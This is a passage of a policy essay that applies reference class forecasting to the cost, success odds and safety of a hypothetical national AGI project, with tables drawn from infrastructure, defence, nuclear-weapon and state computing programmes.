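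Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rules are the best protection against lock-in in any of these designs, but they would face heavy pressure once the companies had merged and Congress had spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Contractors, local politicians and the armed forces would all have reasons to continue, and every pause would seem to help China. Her board could refuse to approve a training run, but Congress could replace the board. A government that wants a chance to stop should keep the companies separate until it is sure, because merging them is much easier than recreating them.

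Keeping several developers also increases the risk of a disaster. Suppose each of three independent laboratories has a 50 percent chance of discovering how to make advanced AI safe. The chance that at least one succeeds is 88 percent, compared with 50 percent for a single project. But if each also has a 5 percent chance of causing a disaster, the chance that at least one does is 14 percent instead of 5. Warp Speed did not have this problem, because a vaccine that failed its trial harmed few people and the government could buy another. Real laboratories may be less independent than this example assumes, since they use similar methods and hire one another's staff. That would reduce both the benefit and the added danger of having several.

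## Which past projects to use in forecasting a national AGI project

A government choosing among these designs would want to know how much a project is likely to cost and how likely it is to reach AGI. Reference class forecasting estimates both from the results of similar past projects (the reference class) instead of from the details of the plan. The method has a fair record in forecasting road projects. For AGI, the difficulty is deciding which past projects are similar.

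### How the method works

Suppose a city wants to build a tram line. Its planners collect records of finished tram lines, list how far each went over budget, and judge where their own line is likely to fall on that list. If half of the past lines overran by more than 40 percent, the planners add 40 percent to their estimate for an even chance of staying within budget. For an 80 percent chance, they add enough to have covered the overruns on 80 percent of the past lines. They don't try to predict specific problems, such as strikes or buried pipes.

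Planners may have good reasons to expect their project to do better than most. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes a version of the method that takes their opinion into account but discounts it if such opinions have been unreliable. The discount depends on r, the correlation between past guesses and actual results, which here runs from 0 (useless) to 1 (perfect):

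corrected forecast = class average + r × (planners' guess − class average)

If projects in the class overran by 50 percent on average, the planners expect a 10 percent overrun, and r is 0.3, the corrected forecast is 50 + 0.3 × (10 − 50), or 38 percent. Nobody has a record of past guesses about AGI projects to calculate r from, so a cautious forecaster would set it low.

### Whether it improves estimates

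Britain made the method compulsory for large transport projects in 2003. *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure investment* (Park, 2021) compared 39 transport projects that the government approved afterwards with 50 large public projects from the two decades before. The average overrun fell from 38 percent to 5 percent. British planners had aimed for a 50 percent chance of staying within budget, and 62 percent of the later projects stayed within budget. Planners of 68 American projects used computer simulations instead and aimed for a 70 percent chance, but only 53 percent of those projects stayed within budget.

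The British improvement is probably smaller than it looks. Of the 39 later projects, 35 were roads, which overran by only 15 percent on average in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data, whereas the earlier group covered large public projects in general. When Park compared only British and American roads, the difference was not statistically significant. Park's study also left out cancelled projects. And a larger budget reduces the overrun without making the road cheaper, although it gives politicians a more realistic price.

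*Reference class forecasting*, by Cantarelli, Davis and colleagues, reviews 61 papers and reports generally favourable but mixed results. In one study of 52 projects, forecasts became more accurate when the researchers matched projects on more characteristics, but each added characteristic left fewer projects in the class and made the results less reliable.

Some well-known projects cost more than even their corrected forecasts. *Reference Class Forecasting and its application to fusion power plant cost estimates* (Brown, Lux and Cowan) describes a 2004 review of a £320 million plan for a tram in Edinburgh. The reviewers calculated that a budget of £400 million had an 80 percent chance of being enough, but warned that even this was probably too low because nobody had yet decided to build the tram. It opened three years late and cost £628 million in 2004 prices.

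Denmark used reference class forecasting to set a budget of 23.6 billion kroner for new railway signals in 2009. *The processes of public megaproject cost estimation* (Themsen, 2019) reports that the managers later announced they would spend the whole 4.3 billion kroner reserve, finish at least nine years late and deliver less than planned. Themsen concludes that the method does not make estimates more accurate.

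Neither one railway nor one tram can establish that, because if planners budget for an 80 percent chance of staying within budget, one project in five should still overrun. Park's roads, most of which are little known, are better evidence than either case, but a national AGI project would have much less in common with a road.

### Nuclear waste and fusion

Forecasters have used the method for projects with few precedents. In *Quantitative Cost and Schedule Risk Analysis of Nuclear Waste Storage*, Budzier, Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2018) estimated the cost of burying Switzerland's nuclear waste. They found only 22 comparable waste stores with usable cost figures, so they considered adding 194 nuclear power stations and 31 underground mines. They found no statistically significant difference between the overruns of the stores and those of the power stations, so they combined the two groups.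 They left out the mines, which had overrun by less than the nuclear projects.

In the resulting class of 216 projects, planners would have needed to add 67 percent to their estimates for an even chance of staying within budget, and 202 percent for an 80 percent chance. For Switzerland, this meant a budget of about 14 billion francs for an even chance, or 25 billion for an 80 percent chance. The official figure was 12 billion, which already included some allowance for risk.

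The choice of class determined much of this result. Power stations made up 90 percent of the class, and with so few waste stores the tests could have detected only a large difference. The 11 shallower mines did not differ significantly from the waste stores either. A deep waste repository also resembles a deep mine. The median deep mine in the study finished exactly on budget, so someone who chose deep mines as the class would have added nothing to the budget for an even chance of staying within it.

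Fusion forecasters have even less to work with, because nobody has built a fusion power plant. STEP, the British prototype programme that Brown and colleagues work on, assembled a reference class of more than 250 projects worth over $600 billion. Woodruff, Durham and colleagues (2026), in *Extension of the Fusion Power Plant Costing Standard*, report that such classes include ordinary nuclear reactors, ITER, CERN, space missions and large transport schemes. They question whether risk patterns in one field carry over to another, but see no other practical way to base the correction on evidence.

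STEP keeps the resulting uplift confidential. As a check, Brown and colleagues compared a few projects whose figures are public and found an average increase of 118 percent. They warn that the sample was too small, since the usual advice is to use at least 20 to 30 projects. Anyone forecasting an AGI project would have to assemble a similar mix of projects, and the forecast would depend on which ones they included.

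### A $500 billion project in five classes

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Suppose an insurer wants to know the chance that a 60-year-old man who smokes and runs marathons will live to 80. The estimate will be lower if the insurer groups him with smokers and higher if it groups him with runners. A class of people exactly like him would contain only him. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that versions of the problem affect all the main theories of probability, including those that treat probability as a degree of personal belief. A forecaster therefore can't escape it by calling the forecast a personal judgement.

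Suppose a government approves a $500 billion AGI project. The project would belong to several classes at once, and the average cost ratios that Flyvbjerg and colleagues published in 2026 give a different forecast for each:

| Class | Reason to choose it | Average cost ratio | Forecast cost | Share of class that overran by more than 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity transmission | Data centres repeat standard units, as power lines do | 1.08 | $540 billion | 4% |
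| Defence | The armed forces might run it in secret | 1.52 | $760 billion | 20% |
| Aerospace | Engineers would be building something new | 1.60 | $800 billion | 42% |
| IT | The product is software | 1.73 | $865 billion | 18% |
| Nuclear power | It would be huge, complicated and closely regulated | 2.20 | $1.1 trillion | 55% |

The highest forecast is about twice the lowest. A supporter could base a forecast on power lines and an opponent could base one on reactors, and both could fairly claim to be using evidence from past projects.

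All five forecasts also assume that the pattern holds for projects far larger than those in the data. The type with the largest projects averages $19.5 billion per project, and a national AGI project would equal a tenth of the combined value of all the projects in the comparison.

The ratios also cover only cost growth after the final decision to build. Eliasson found that early estimates for Swedish roads and railways rose by almost 60 percent before that decision. If the $500 billion came from a speech and the estimate rose by the same proportion, the approved budget would be about $800 billion. The defence ratio would then bring the final cost to about $1.2 trillion.

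### Why the average can mislead

When a class of projects has a fat tail, few of them end up near the average. Suppose that nine out of ten projects finish exactly on budget and the tenth costs 8.3 times its estimate. Their average ratio is 1.73, the same as for IT projects. A forecast based on that average would put a $500 billion project at $865 billion, but the project would cost $500 billion in nine cases out of ten and $4.15 trillion in the other. A government that set aside $865 billion would have $365 billion too much in the nine cases and be about $3.3 trillion short in the tenth.

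Real IT projects vary more than this, but the table has the same problem. A treasury that could afford at most $750 billion should worry more about aerospace than IT, even though aerospace has the lower average. A treasury that had promised to pay whatever the project cost should worry more about IT, because of its small chance of extremely high costs.

In a small class, one extreme case can also move the average a long way. Adding one store that cost 20 times its estimate to the 25 nuclear waste stores in Flyvbjerg and colleagues' data would raise the average ratio of actual to estimated cost from 3.33 to 3.97.

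A budget is more useful when stated with the chance that it will be enough. In Budzier and colleagues' nuclear class, a project estimated at $500 billion would need a budget of $835 billion for an even chance of having enough, about $1.5 trillion for an 80 percent chance and $2.6 trillion for a 95 percent chance. Congress would probably cancel the project or reduce its aims before paying $2.6 trillion, so a forecaster should treat the high figures partly as warnings that the project might never finish.

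### The chance of reaching AGI

The cost ratios come from finished projects, so the chance of technical success needs a separate forecast. Better reference classes for that forecast are programmes to build nuclear weapons and state programmes to build advanced computers. The computing class below consists of the Fifth Generation, Strategic Computing, the Human Brain Project and the Exascale Computing Project. Only the last clearly reached its main goal. The final column gives 95 percent confidence intervals, which show the range of true success rates reasonably consistent with so few cases.

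| Class | Successes | Success rate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated bomb programmes, in Hymans's count | 10 of 17 | 59% | 33–82% |
| Those that began in 1970 or later | 3 of 10 | 30% | 7–65% |
| State computing and AI programmes | 1 of 4 | 25% | 1–81% |

These ranges are too wide to settle an argument between an optimist and a pessimist, and they still understate the uncertainty. The calculation assumes that the programmes were independent and had the same odds of success, which was not true of the bomb programmes. It also ignores doubt about which programmes succeeded. Counting the Fifth Generation as a success because its parallel computers worked would raise the success rate for computing programmes to 50 percent, with a range of 7 to 93 percent.

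The age of some projects is another problem. *Reference Class Forecasting for Hong Kong's Major Roadworks Projects* (2017) excluded roads begun before 1993 because planning practices had changed since then. AI has changed far more since the 1980s, which is a good reason to exclude the Fifth Generation and Strategic Computing. But that would leave two programmes, one that aimed to simulate a brain and one that prepared software for faster supercomputers, and neither is much like a project to build AGI.

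### Whether AI is too unusual to compare

Forecasting a project from past ones requires only that they be statistically similar. *Quality Control and Due Diligence in Project Management* (2013) makes this point in response to rail forecasters who said their projects were unique, as people who run large projects often do. Each railway has its own route and ground, but railways as a group tend to cost more and attract fewer passengers than planners expect. Flyvbjerg reports that managers who see their projects as unique perform significantly worse than others. He attributes this to their reluctance to learn from other projects, although unusual projects may also be harder.

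*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) advises against using the method for power stations with radically different designs. AGI might well be too different from past projects for the method to apply. If so, the planners' own estimate isn't based on experience either, and they should widen their range of forecasts instead of returning to the original $500 billion.

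Forecasters can account for differences between an AGI project and past projects by starting from the past success rate and adjusting it for evidence about the AGI project. Suppose they start from the 30 percent success rate of later bomb programmes, or odds of 3 to 7. AI systems have improved steadily, and the forecasters judge that such a record is four times as likely before a success as before a failure. The odds become 12 to 7, or 63 percent. If they start from the 59 percent rate for all bomb programmes, the same evidence raises it to 85 percent. The factor of four is a guess, but a critic can dispute it more easily than a general claim that AI is different.

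### Whether data centres make the cost predictable

A more specific objection is that most of the money would go on chips and data centres, which companies build in repeated units. Solar farms are also built this way, and they went over budget by only 1 percent on average. Repeated units also tend to get cheaper to build. In the 1930s the engineer Theodore Wright noticed that each doubling of aircraft production cut the labour needed for the next aircraft by 20 percent, so three doublings would cut it by about half.

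This is a good argument for a low cost ratio on the parts that companies already build routinely, but Flyvbjerg and colleagues have no data-centre figures to test it against. A state project might also lose some of the advantage, because a secret site with unusual security and its own new reactors would be closer to a bespoke project than an ordinary data centre. Even if every data centre opened on time, the project's researchers might not know how to turn the computing power into AGI.

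### What a state project would add

Companies are steadily improving AI models without a national project. If they might reach AGI anyway, the government needs to know how much its project would change the outcome.

Suppose companies would have a 60 percent chance of reaching AGI by a certain date on their own, and a national project would raise this to 70 percent. The project would probably succeed, but it would have added only 10 percentage points. If merging the companies instead eliminated a promising approach and lowered the chance to 55 percent, the government would have made AGI by that date less likely. The project would still succeed more often than not, and its leaders would probably take the credit.

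The project's cost should also exclude what companies would have spent anyway. If they would have spent $400 billion of the $500 billion, the project adds only $100 billion, plus any extra overrun. Berg and Ho estimate that pooling American computing power would bring progress forward by about a year, which is more useful to a government than a success rate.

Past crash programmes offer little evidence about how much a national AGI project would add to what companies would achieve anyway. No company was about to build an atomic bomb or land people on the Moon, so private efforts would have produced almost none of what the Manhattan Project and Apollo achieved. The Human Genome Project is a better precedent because a company, Celera, was sequencing the genome at the same time. But Celera used the public project's data, and nobody can observe how quickly it would have finished without that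 project.

### A forecast in four parts

A forecaster who divides the project into parts can choose a suitable class for each, instead of one class for everything. In this invented division of the $500 billion, construction includes chips and electricity:

| Part | Budget | Class used for cost | Forecast cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Construction | $400 billion | Electricity transmission | $432 billion |
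| Research | $60 billion | IT | $104 billion |
| Security | $25 billion | Defence | $38 billion |
| Safety | $15 billion | Aerospace | $24 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | | $598 billion |

The project's total cost depends mostly on construction. If a secret site and new reactors made construction run over budget the way nuclear power stations do, construction would cost $880 billion and the whole project about $1.05 trillion, so planners should decide early whether to build standard data centres or something new.

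Each part also needs its own forecast of whether it will work. Construction is the easiest to forecast, because companies build data centres regularly. For research, the bomb and computing programmes give only the very wide ranges above.

The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent for security, since Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union a description of the plutonium bomb. It would be hard to estimate the risk of theft from a list of other secret projects because successful thefts often stay hidden. A project with no known leaks may have had good security or undetected spies.

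No class of past projects is a good basis for forecasting the safety of an AGI project. The Space Shuttle lost two crews in 135 flights, so engineers could eventually calculate an accident rate, and NASA could investigate each loss before flying again. Nobody has tried to control a system smarter than people, and a serious failure might leave no chance to try again. A forecaster can use past tests of AI models as evidence, but must judge how well the results would apply to a much more capable system.

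Suppose the chances of success are 95 percent for construction, 50 percent for research, 60 percent for security and 70 percent for safety, where each figure assumes that the earlier parts have worked. The chance that all four work is 20 percent. There is also a 14 percent chance that the project reaches AGI without working safety methods, whether or not anyone steals the model. If the chance of success in research rose to 80 percent and the other figures stayed the same, the chance that all four work would rise to 32 percent, but the chance of AGI without working safety methods would also rise, to 23 percent. A forecast that gave only the chance of reaching AGI would count that 23 percent as success.
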